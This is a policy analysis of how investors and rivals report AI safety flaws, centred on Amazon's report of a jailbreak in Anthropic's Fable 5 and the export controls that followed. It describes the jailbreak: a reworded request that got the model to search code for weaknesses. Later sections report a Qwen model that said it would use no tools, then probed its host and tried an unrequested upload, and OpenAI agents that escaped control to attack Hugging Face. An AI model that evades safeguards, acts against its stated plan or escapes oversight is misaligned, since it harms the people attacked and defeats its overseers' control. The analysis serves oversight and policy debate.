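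Verification involves more judgement, so a conflict of interest can influence it more. If Amazon had to decide whether an ambiguous jailbreak was serious enough to report, it would know that a $5 fall in Anthropic's share price could cost it around $17 billion. It might sincerely conclude that the flaw was minor, even if it would sincerely judge a similar flaw serious in a competitor in which it had no stake.

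Enforcement is the hardest part. Amazon would have reason to wait too long before cutting off Anthropic, because it would lose revenue and damage its own investment. SpaceX has no reported stake in Anthropic and could use the freed computers for Grok, so it might have reason to act too early. Even if Amazon sold its Anthropic shares, the problem would remain, because Amazon would still compete with Anthropic and earn money as its supplier.

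A regulator could use cloud providers' records without relying on their judgement. Providers would report computing use in a standard form, disclose any stake they hold in the customer and any competing product they offer, and pass on evidence of serious safety problems. An independent body would then test the model and decide whether to restrict it. The law would also need to protect developers by barring providers from using this information to improve their own models.

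The regulator would have to combine records from several companies. Anthropic rents computers from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, so none of them can see all of its training. Comparing their reports would also make it harder for any one provider to shield its investment or exaggerate a competitor's problem. But computing records show only that a developer is training or running a large model. To learn that a safeguard has failed, the regulator would still need someone to test the model and be willing to share the result.

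## What happened when Amazon reported a flaw in Anthropic's model?

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon got past a safeguard in Anthropic's new model, Fable 5, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the US government about it. A day later the government restricted the model, and Anthropic took it offline worldwide. This is the most detailed known case of a strategic investor reporting a developer it partly owned.

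### From release to shutdown in four days

In April, Anthropic had released Mythos, a model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Amazon and Microsoft were among the first 12 members.

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners and Fable 5 to the public. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the planned release several times and officials had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Trump had ordered a voluntary review framework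 for such models a week before the release, but agencies had until August to design it.

Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 after its release and found a jailbreak. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Jassy had a call with White House officials about an unrelated subject. Two people familiar with Amazon said he brought up the jailbreak and the officials encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Bessent was leading the administration's response to Mythos, largely because cyberattacks could threaten the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models. That night Amazon shared a report of its findings with officials, according to Axios.

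On Friday the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export control directive, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Export controls prohibit sending a product to certain foreign countries or people without government permission. President Trump had approved the decision, according to a Wall Street Journal account in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

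The directive, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get permission before letting anyone abroad or any foreign national in the US use either model. US rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the government had never before used export controls to stop access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

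Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks ended on Tuesday 16 June without a settlement. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and on 1 July the public regained access to Fable 5, which had been available for a little over three days before becoming unavailable for nearly three weeks.

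### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Fable 5's safeguards block many requests to search software for security weaknesses. Amazon's researchers presented such a request as ordinary programming work, and the model complied.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the research after Anthropic sent it to her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had used open-source code with publicly known weaknesses and new code with weaknesses they had planted. They needed several manual steps to turn the model's answers into scripts for testing repairs. Anthropic added that in one case the model wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a weakness.

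Fable 5 refused the plain request but accepted the reworded one, so the researchers did get past a safeguard. Moussouris argued that what they did was everyday defensive work and did not bypass a guardrail. The main disagreement is about how much an attacker would have gained.

Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same weaknesses. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but dozens of security professionals also signed an open letter saying that competing models could reproduce the reported findings, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read Amazon's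 research, so the letter is better evidence about AI models in general than about this jailbreak.

Anthropic's comparison used known and planted weaknesses, which are fairly easy targets, so a weaker model's success with them does not show what Fable 5 could do with the same prompts on harder code. Anthropic said that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its account includes no tests on harder targets.

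The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic improved them. According to Anthropic, the CAISI researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If that account is accurate, the department had restricted a model whose safeguards its own specialists rated highly.

Strong safeguards can still be bypassed. Britain's AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer automated tasks within days. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's documentation, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS. In April the institute had taken six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, meaning one that works across many kinds of forbidden request. The US government did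 not impose export controls on GPT-5.5. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because they were less capable than Mythos.

### Where the accounts conflict

David Sacks, a White House adviser and former AI czar, wrote on X the day after the shutdown that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Reuters' *Amazon likely voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown* quotes him as saying that Amodei "refused" and that the government then imposed the controls "reluctantly". According to Albergotti's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026), Sacks also accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Sacks may not have witnessed all of this himself. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026)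 reported a few days later that he was stepping back from day-to-day work.

| Who | The flaw | The events | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's spokesperson | No comment | Governments often ask Amazon about security risks | Reuters |
| People familiar with Amazon | Gave access to information useful in a cyberattack | Amazon told Anthropic first; Jassy raised the flaw on a call about something else | Herrera and Nolan |
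| Anthropic | Narrow, and no help beyond what other models offer | The government supplied only verbal evidence and no specific details | Anthropic |
| David Sacks | Serious but easy to resolve | Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model | Albergotti |
| Unnamed officials and a source close to them | A national security threat | Hours of persuasion failed because Anthropic did not take the matter seriously | Axios |
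| Katie Moussouris | Normal defensive work | The controls were hasty and misguided | Luta Security |

The accounts conflict most sharply over how much warning Anthropic received. An official said the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. The Anthropic source said the government gave no earlier sign that it saw a national security threat. Both could be right if the morning calls were about the jailbreak and nobody called it a national security threat until 1 p.m. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* placed the 90-minute deadline after the 5:21 p.m. letter, but Axios put it before the letter, as did Herrera and Nolan.

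Neither side disputes that Anthropic kept Fable 5 online when officials first asked it not to. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access". But pausing access was the only one of those steps Anthropic could realistically have taken in 90 minutes, since building a fix and satisfying the government took more than two weeks.

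### Had officials already wanted controls?

Amazon's conduct looks different if the government asked for its opinion. According to Nolan, Politico quoted a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the government had asked. The people who spoke to Herrera and Nolan also knew Amazon's side, but they described Jassy raising the jailbreak himself. The two accounts may refer to different moments, since officials did ask Jassy to repeat his warning to Bessent. Amazon's public statement that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel" suggests a request but doesn't confirm one. Amazon also did not confirm that it had spoken to officials about Anthropic.

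At least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, Axios reported, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, called a meeting of top White House officials in response. Nobody has publicly named these companies. Competitors of Anthropic could gain from a shutdown without losing money on a stake, while customers or security companies probably had less to gain. It is also unclear whether the companies had found the same jailbreak independently, which would have given the government better evidence, or had heard about Amazon's.

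Some officials wanted to act before Fable 5 was released publicly. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had already been pressing for emergency export controls, according to Herrera and Nolan. The government had approved a list of 111 additional organisations for Project Glasswing, and Anthropic then disclosed that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the AI developer had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. Some news reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

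Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* pointed out that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post. The Post's account is convenient for Amazon because it presents Jassy's warning as only the last in a series of reasons for the controls. But the account has some outside support, since a person familiar with the decision told Albergotti that suspected Chinese access to Mythos was part of the reason for the controls. Anthropic, however, said the White House had not mentioned this in their talks about the jailbreak.

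The administration had also been fighting Anthropic for months. It had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Sacks denied that this dispute had played any part, while Senator Mark Warner said that the administration's open hostility to Anthropic raised serious questions about its motives. Jassy's call clearly affected the timing, but it is much less clear whether officials would have restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 without it. If they already wanted controls, that would help explain why they acted within a day on a flaw that outside experts considered minor.

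### Why did Amazon tell the government?

Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026) called Jassy a member of Anthropic's board. That is unconfirmed and probably wrong. Amazon holds non-voting shares and a right to advise Anthropic's managers, neither of which amounts to a board seat. A board seat would have made Amazon's position even stranger, because a director has a legal duty of loyalty to Anthropic that a non-voting shareholder like Amazon does not.

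Amazon had an ordinary business reason to test Fable 5, because it offers Claude to its own cloud customers and would be embarrassed too if one of them misused it. This concern for security explains why Amazon told Anthropic promptly and why Jassy said that other developers' models worried him too. It does not fully explain why Jassy spoke to Bessent only two days after Fable 5 became public. People who find a flaw in ordinary software usually give its maker weeks to repair it before they tell others. Anthropic may have replied that the flaw was too minor to need a repair, as it later argued to officials, and Amazon might then have concluded that telling Anthropic privately had not worked. However, none of the published accounts describes Anthropic's reply.

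Jassy may not have planned to report anything. If he mentioned the flaw in passing while talking to officials about something else, that would explain why the warning came so soon and went first to people who were not responsible for AI models. But he later made a separate call to a cabinet secretary, and Amazon supplied a written report. The people who described the warning as unplanned were familiar with Amazon's side, and Amazon benefits if Anthropic and its customers believe them.

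Competition was the motive critics suspected most. Gizmodo's *Why Would Amazon’s CEO Try to Kneecap Anthropic by Tattling to Trump?* noted that, less than a month after Amazon's April investment, Anthropic had reportedly committed $200 billion to Google's cloud and agreed to rent computers from SpaceX. Google's AI chips compete with Amazon's. Amazon also sells an AI agent that finds and repairs security weaknesses, the kind of work Anthropic was promoting Mythos for. Gizmodo suggested that Jassy might have been warning a partner that was spending its money elsewhere, though it doubted that a short shutdown would help Amazon's agent much.

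Deliberately attacking Anthropic would have been expensive for Amazon. At the April value of Amazon's stake, about $74 billion, every 1% fall in Anthropic's value would have cost Amazon about $740 million. Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter came from Anthropic. Anthropic was also preparing a stock-market listing that would eventually make it easier for Amazon to sell its shares. Customers who lost Fable 5 could turn to OpenAI or Google as easily as to Amazon's products. Jassy also told Bessent that every developer's models worried him, which was odd if he wanted to damage Anthropic in particular.

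Amazon may also have reported the jailbreak to protect its relationship with the government. Public agencies are important customers of its cloud business, and officials would have been angry to learn later that Amazon had known about the jailbreak and not told them. Amazon would have had more reason to worry about this if officials had asked for its opinion. This motive is consistent with Amazon's decision to stay out of the later negotiations between Anthropic and the government, which let it avoid taking sides. No document or named witness has confirmed this motive.

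The most likely explanation combines several of these. Amazon tested the model because it hosts Claude, Jassy mentioned the result because he was already speaking to officials, and he could hardly refuse once they asked him to tell Bessent. A competitive motive fits the evidence least well, because the likely loss was large and immediate and any gain was speculative.

If the flaw was as minor as Anthropic believed, an investor that considered only its own profits would have told Anthropic and no one else. Amazon went further despite its stake in the company. But Jassy may not have realised how much he was risking, because no government had responded to a jailbreak in this way before. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether he expected export controls, though they thought he almost certainly knew about the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. The next investor to find a flaw will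 know that reporting it to the US government can lead to a model being taken off the market within a day.

That knowledge could discourage both investors and developers from reporting. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the directive might make AI companies less open with the government about their models, according to Nolan. The episode seems to have done Amazon no lasting financial harm. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, according to Bove, and its valuation when it listed on the stock market was well above that.

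### What Congress asked

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask about the department's legal authority, technical evaluations, review process and criteria for restoring access (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). On 3 August, five senators sent nine questions to Lutnick and other senior officials and requested answers within 30 days (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). The senators asked how the administration would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger, and how an accused company could present technical evidence or appeal.

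None of the senators' nine questions concerned Amazon. The senators did not ask whether officials had requested Amazon's opinion, which other companies had called, or whether officials had considered the callers' financial interests. They did ask about a right to reply, which would still help in such cases because a developer can often point out what a competitor might gain from a report.

Amazon gave several news organisations the same brief statement in June. No fuller explanation from Amazon or Jassy has since become public. Anthropic said that Amazon did work with it and the government to review the evidence.

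### The repair and its cost in false alarms

To get Fable 5 back on the market, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests or answers. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time.

Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it called a safety margin. Without this margin, a small mistake by the classifiers would let a dangerous request through. With it, someone who gets past them will often reach only material from the wide band of doubtful requests. Anthropic placed Amazon's finding in that band. A more serious jailbreak would unlock a specific harmful ability, and a universal one would unlock a whole class of them.

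The new classifier blocks a wider range of requests, including more innocent ones during routine programming. Anthropic did not publish how many, but even a low error rate can cause many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 out of a million daily programming requests use the jailbreak. A classifier that catches 99 of them and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest would block about 5,000 innocent requests, so about 98% of the requests it blocked would be harmless.

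Defenders bear much of this burden because their work resembles an attacker's. Moussouris had warned that Anthropic could not remove the behaviour without making the model worse at repairing software. The day after Fable 5 returned, Moussouris complained that the restrictions were still slowing defenders down.

The safety benefit seems small by comparison. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had found in its own tests that Opus 4.8 could identify the same weaknesses and write the same exploit, so an attacker had little need of Fable 5 for the tasks in Amazon's report. The classifier may still make it harder to extend the technique to something that only Fable 5 can do.

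### What Anthropic promised the government

Anthropic made four commitments on 30 June, some of which extended work that it was already doing with the government:

- For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give selected agencies early access to both the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help the testers.
- When it identifies significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse, it will quickly investigate and notify the government, and share the new safeguards for independent testing.
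- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
- It will work towards a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

The promise to notify the government matters most for safety reporting, because it covers significant jailbreaks that nobody has yet exploited, which California's law leaves out. A developer that keeps this promise gives officials its own account early, so a call from an investor is less likely to surprise them. But the promise has no fixed deadline or penalty, and Anthropic decides what counts as significant. Anthropic thought Amazon's finding was minor, so it might not have reported the flaw that led to the promise.

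Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform where researchers report security flaws, and said it was creating a team to monitor its main jailbreak reporting channels around the clock. These changes give outside researchers a clearer route to Anthropic, but they make little difference to an investor such as Amazon, which could already reach the company directly.

### How would Amazon's finding score?

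Officials and Anthropic had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has proposed a scale with four criteria, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its June outline describes what would count as low or high on each criterion but gives no numbers. As an illustration, the table scores Amazon's finding from 0 to 3 on each criterion.

| Criterion | What it measures | Evidence on Amazon's finding | Score |
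|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools | Eight less capable models could write the same exploit demonstration | 0 |
| Breadth | How many distinct offensive tasks the technique works for | It found several weaknesses and produced one exploit | 1 |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | The rewording was simple, but further steps were manual | 1 |
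| Discoverability | How easily others can obtain the technique | Researchers found it within two days, and the press then described it | 3 |

The scores average 1.25 out of 3, which seems to indicate a moderate problem. Multiplying them gives zero. The reason for multiplying is that a technique that adds nothing to existing tools does no extra harm, even if it is easy and well known. Anthropic's outline does not say how to combine the criteria, and in a case like this one the result depends largely on which method is used.

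Capability gain is also what Anthropic and the government disagreed about. An official who believed that the technique could enable Mythos-level hacking would score capability gain 3 instead of 0. That would raise the average to 2 and the product from 0 to 9, out of a possible 81. The scale would have shown both sides which test to run first, though it would not have settled the argument on 11 June.

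CNAS proposed a similar scale four days before Anthropic published its own. It rates a jailbreak by how many kinds of request it works for, how dangerous the results are and how many people could obtain the technique. Its fourth criterion, depth, is missing from Anthropic's list. Depth measures whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also during long tasks that a model carries out alone. This could matter a great deal for hacking, which often takes many steps.

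Amazon, Microsoft and Google have useful experience for this work because they test models, host them and defend large computer systems. They also own shares in Anthropic and sell their own models, so a lenient scale would protect both their investments and their products. The definition of capability gain could introduce bias because it compares a jailbroken model with "existing widely available tools". Each time one of these companies releases a more powerful model, that baseline rises, and the same jailbreak in another company's model scores lower.

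Anthropic's outline does not specify who would check a developer's scores, or whether a company that reports a jailbreak must disclose its stake in the developer. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak and try it on models from across the industry. Under that process, Bessent could have sent Amazon's report to government testers and asked whether weaker models could do the same thing, before Commerce decided whether to restrict Fable 5.

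## Have other rivals or investors reported AI developers, and can such reports be trusted?

Amazon is the only shareholder publicly named as having reported a safety flaw in a developer's model to the authorities. Competitors and one former backer have made other complaints since 2024, mostly about how a company was organised or whether it had copied someone else's technology. A company can correctly report that a rival broke the rules for charities without knowing anything about how dangerous the rival's models are.

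### Complaints about OpenAI's structure

In late 2024, OpenAI was planning to convert its business into a for-profit company. On 12 December, Meta, which builds competing models, wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and urged him to block the plan. Reuters' *Meta urges California attorney general to stop OpenAI from becoming for-profit* (2024) reports Meta's warning that other start-ups would copy OpenAI to gain the advantages of nonprofit status. Engadget's *Now Meta is trying to stop OpenAI’s for-profit conversion too* quotes Meta's description of such ventures as "notionally charitable until they are potentially profitable". Bonta didn't have to trust Meta, because its argument rested on charity law and OpenAI's known history of raising money, not on a claim that a model was dangerous.

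CalMatters (2025) noted that Elon Musk was already suing to stop OpenAI's conversion. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it, then started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. In January 2025 his lawyer sent a letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, to make it auction its charitable assets. A month later Musk led a $97.4 billion bid for those assets, which OpenAI rejected. An official who read only the January letter would not have known that Musk was about to bid for the assets himself.

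Neither complaint stopped the restructuring. The two attorneys general did their own reviews and decided in October 2025 not to object, after OpenAI made commitments about its governance, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Calls For Investigation Into Musk By California, Delaware*. In April 2026 OpenAI asked the same two officials to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior". It had an obvious interest too, since Musk's lawsuit was weeks from trial. OpenAI said he was seeking more than $100 billion from its nonprofit foundation, enough to cripple it, according to Mint's *OpenAI urges California, Delaware to investigate Musk's 'anti-competitive behavior'*.

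Elon Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026. A nine-person jury deliberated for about two hours and found that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* pointed out that the jury had not rejected his argument on its merits. OpenAI's lawyers called the suit a tactic to slow down a competitor, which Musk denied.

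The trial still added to what the public knows about safety. Witnesses testified under oath about matters that had little to do with charity law, including that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's approval. Whatever his motives, Musk could afford to pursue the case that brought out this testimony.

### Reports that Chinese developers copied American models

In February 2026 OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that its Chinese competitor DeepSeek was using distillation (training one model on another's output) to "free-ride" on American models. OpenAI said it had detected new methods designed to evade its defences, according to a memo described by the Taipei Times (2026).

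Anthropic published more detailed accusations eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It said three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, and about 150,000, or roughly 1%, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

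These figures come from Anthropic's own customer records, which outsiders can't inspect. Anthropic acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate method that developers routinely use on their own models, and Fortune (2026) questioned where copying ends and standard industry practice begins. Mahmood, a witness at a House hearing in April, pointed out that Google and xAI have made similar accusations. Their agreement gives Anthropic's claims some support, but all these companies have a commercial interest in the issue because they lose customers to cheap Chinese models. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that US officials estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in annual profit.

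The government took the complaints seriously. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, issued a memo accusing actors in China and elsewhere of industrial-scale distillation. He also raised a safety concern, quoted by ASIS International, that copying lets foreign developers deliberately remove security protections.

That is plausible, because a copied model can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards. But Anthropic's account records show only who used Claude and how much, so someone would have to test a Chinese model to find out whether it helps people build weapons. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration, told Tom's Hardware that many American developers' safety views were "very genuinely held". He also argued in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that these developers' commercial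 position is vulnerable. Restrictions on Chinese models would help protect that position.

### Reports about autonomous agents

On 23 October 2026, the Canadian developer Cohere tested a Chinese competitor's model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, by asking it to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools, but it then checked what was on its host computer and tried to upload a test file to one of Alibaba's servers in Beijing. The upload failed because Cohere's test environment had no internet connection.

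Cohere published its findings three days later. It said the behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, but that a service handling 10 million actions a week could see as many as 100 attempts, according to CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*. Cohere could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. If Qwen was trained in simulated environments that stored files on Alibaba's servers, it might have learned to save files there.

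Cohere, which sells its own models to governments, asked them to clarify whether restrictions on Chinese AI also cover models run on government computers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026). Critics said Cohere had steered Alibaba's model by typing the beginning of a network command and letting the model fill in the address. Cohere replied that the original attempt had happened without this help. It released its raw test records and a script for reproducing the behaviour, which led one early sceptic to take the evidence more seriously, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*.

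In a more serious incident in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face, which had noticed the attack, told it days later. Hugging Face hosts many free models that compete with OpenAI's, but it had reason to report an attack on its own systems even without a commercial motive.

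Bonta sued OpenAI in November, a year after he let its restructuring go ahead. His office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report and an independent one, and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major developer has found.

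| Report | Subject | Reporter's interest | Evidence | Outside check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta to California, 2024 | Structure | Competes with OpenAI | Legal argument from public facts | State review | Restructuring went ahead with conditions |
| Musk to two states and a court, 2024–2026 | Structure | Former backer, competitor and bidder | Documents and testimony | State reviews; no court ruling on the merits | Restructuring went ahead; lawsuit failed as too late |
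| OpenAI to two states, 2026 | Competition | Defendant in Musk's lawsuit | Its account of Musk's conduct | California said it was reviewing the letter | No announced action by the time of the trial |
| OpenAI and Anthropic to Congress, 2026 | Copying | Compete with the accused companies | Their own usage records | Similar claims from other competitors | White House memo |
| Cohere to the public, 2026 | Safety | Sells competing models to governments | Test records and a script | Outside developers | Cause still unknown |
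| Hugging Face to OpenAI, 2026 | Safety | Victim of the attack | Intrusion into its own systems | Independent report commissioned by OpenAI | California sued OpenAI |

### What have investors kept to themselves?

There is no public record of a large investor hiding a dangerous flaw in a developer's model from the authorities. The lack of a record is weak evidence that this has never happened, because both the investor and the developer would have had reasons to keep quiet, and the public would usually learn of such a flaw only through a leak or a lawsuit.

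Strategic investors certainly know about flaws that the public doesn't. Amazon, Google and Microsoft belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose members share safety findings in private. According to the forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, they have already shared security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. Confidentiality makes sense because attackers could use a published jailbreak. Developers may have told officials about some of these flaws themselves, but outsiders can't tell which ones.

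In the California lawsuit, Bonta alleges that OpenAI for weeks ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' computers. He sued OpenAI's foundation and business, not its investors, although the complaint leaves room for up to 100 more defendants. If the state obtains messages between OpenAI and its cloud providers, they may show whether any provider noticed the agents' activity and how it responded.

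Some investors have criticised developers in general terms. After the agent incidents, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "we have to shut the labs down" if their experiments are unsafe, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. This was a strong statement from a company that owns shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, but Huang was arguing against a coordinated slowdown proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, which could reduce Nvidia's chip sales. He did not report a specific flaw that officials could have investigated.

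### Lessons from drug companies' petitions

American drug regulation offers better data on what happens when companies report their competitors. When the patents on a brand-name drug run out, other companies can seek approval for cheaper generic versions. Anyone can file a citizen petition asking the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to refuse or delay approval, for example because a generic may not work the same way as the original. The brand-name company often knows the drug best, but it can earn millions of dollars for each day a petition keeps a generic off the market.

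Carrier and Minniti (2016), in *Citizen Petitions*, examined petitions from 2011 to 2015 that could affect pending approvals of generic drugs. The FDA denied 92% of these petitions, most of which came from brand-name companies, compared with 81% of citizen petitions of all kinds in the previous decade. A denial doesn't prove bad faith, and the FDA agreed at least in part with about one petition in twelve. It would have missed those if it had ignored all petitions from competitors.

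Congress had already passed special rules for such petitions in 2007 and amended them in 2012. The FDA may not delay approval of a generic drug because of a petition unless the delay is necessary to protect public health, and it has 150 days to decide. Petitioners must certify that they have included the unfavourable information they know of, and state when they first learned the facts and who is paying them to file. The FDA (2016) set out the detailed requirements. Karst (2018), in *FDA’s Ninth Annual Report to Congress on 505(q) Citizen Petitions*, explained that the agency must also tell Congress every year how petitions have affected approvals.

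Cohere published the Qwen problem within three days of finding it. The discovery date is useful because a competitor might hold back a finding until it would do the most damage. If Cohere had found the problem in March and published it just before a large government contract, officials would have had reason to ask why it waited.

Competition authorities have long dealt with complaints from rivals. In their 2010 merger guidelines, since replaced, the US Justice Department and the FTC wrote that they did not routinely rely on competitors' overall views of a merger. Higher prices after a merger hurt customers but help competitors, so a competitor that objects may instead fear lower prices. The agencies still used the facts competitors supplied. On its complaint form, the European Commission asks companies to explain their interest in the case and how the conduct affects them.

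Officials could treat safety reports the same way. They would take Amazon's prompts and Fable 5's answers as evidence, but not rely on Amazon's opinion of how dangerous the answers were.

### Do interested reporters find more or exaggerate more?

A competitor has good reason to search for flaws that nobody else is looking for, but also to exaggerate what it finds. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 out of 100 models have a serious flaw. A neutral tester reports 30% of the flawed models and wrongly reports 2% of the sound ones. A competitor reports 60% of the flawed models but wrongly reports 20% of the sound ones. The competitor finds 12 flawed models rather than 6, but more than half of its reports are false, compared with about a fifth of the neutral tester's.

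| | Correct reports | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral tester | 6 | 1.6 | 79% |
| Competitor | 12 | 16 | 43% |
| Competitor, after an independent test | 11.4 | 0.8 | 93% |

The last row assumes that an independent laboratory confirms 95% of real flaws and mistakenly confirms 5% of false alarms. Officials who acted on every report from the competitor without this test would be wrong more than half the time. If the laboratory tested the reports first, officials would find nearly twice as many real flaws as the neutral tester reported, but the laboratory would have to check 28 reports instead of 8. A competitor that sends in many weak reports can also keep the laboratory from checking more important ones.

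How much reporters exaggerate depends on whether they can profit from a false report. In a study of corporate fraud published in 2010, the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of cases in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim part of the public money that the government recovers. Where there were no such rewards, employees exposed only 14%. They found no evidence that the rewards led to more frivolous lawsuits. A whistleblower gets no reward unless the government recovers money, whereas a drug company could profit from the delay its petition caused even if the FDA eventually rejected it.

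A false report about an AI model could keep a rival's product off the market, as a drug petition can. Fable 5 was unavailable for almost three weeks, and a competitor could have won customers during that time whether or not the flaw was serious. Officials can reduce the incentive to make false reports by testing a report before they restrict a model, unless they have good reason to think the danger is immediate.

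Investors may exaggerate less than rivals but report too little. If a company owns a large stake in the developer, publicly reporting a flaw will probably cost it money, so a report is good evidence that the company believes what it says. The company can still be mistaken about how dangerous the flaw is. Independent testing of the reported flaw can catch that mistake, but it can't reveal flaws the investor decided not to report.

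### How could officials test a report?

A reporting form could include fields for the reporter's shares in the developer, supply contracts and competing products, as well as the date of the discovery and any contrary test results. California's form has no fields for these commercial interests. Anyone in Washington could have found out that Amazon owned part of Anthropic, but the other companies that called officials about Fable 5 remain unnamed, so outsiders can't judge what they stood to gain.

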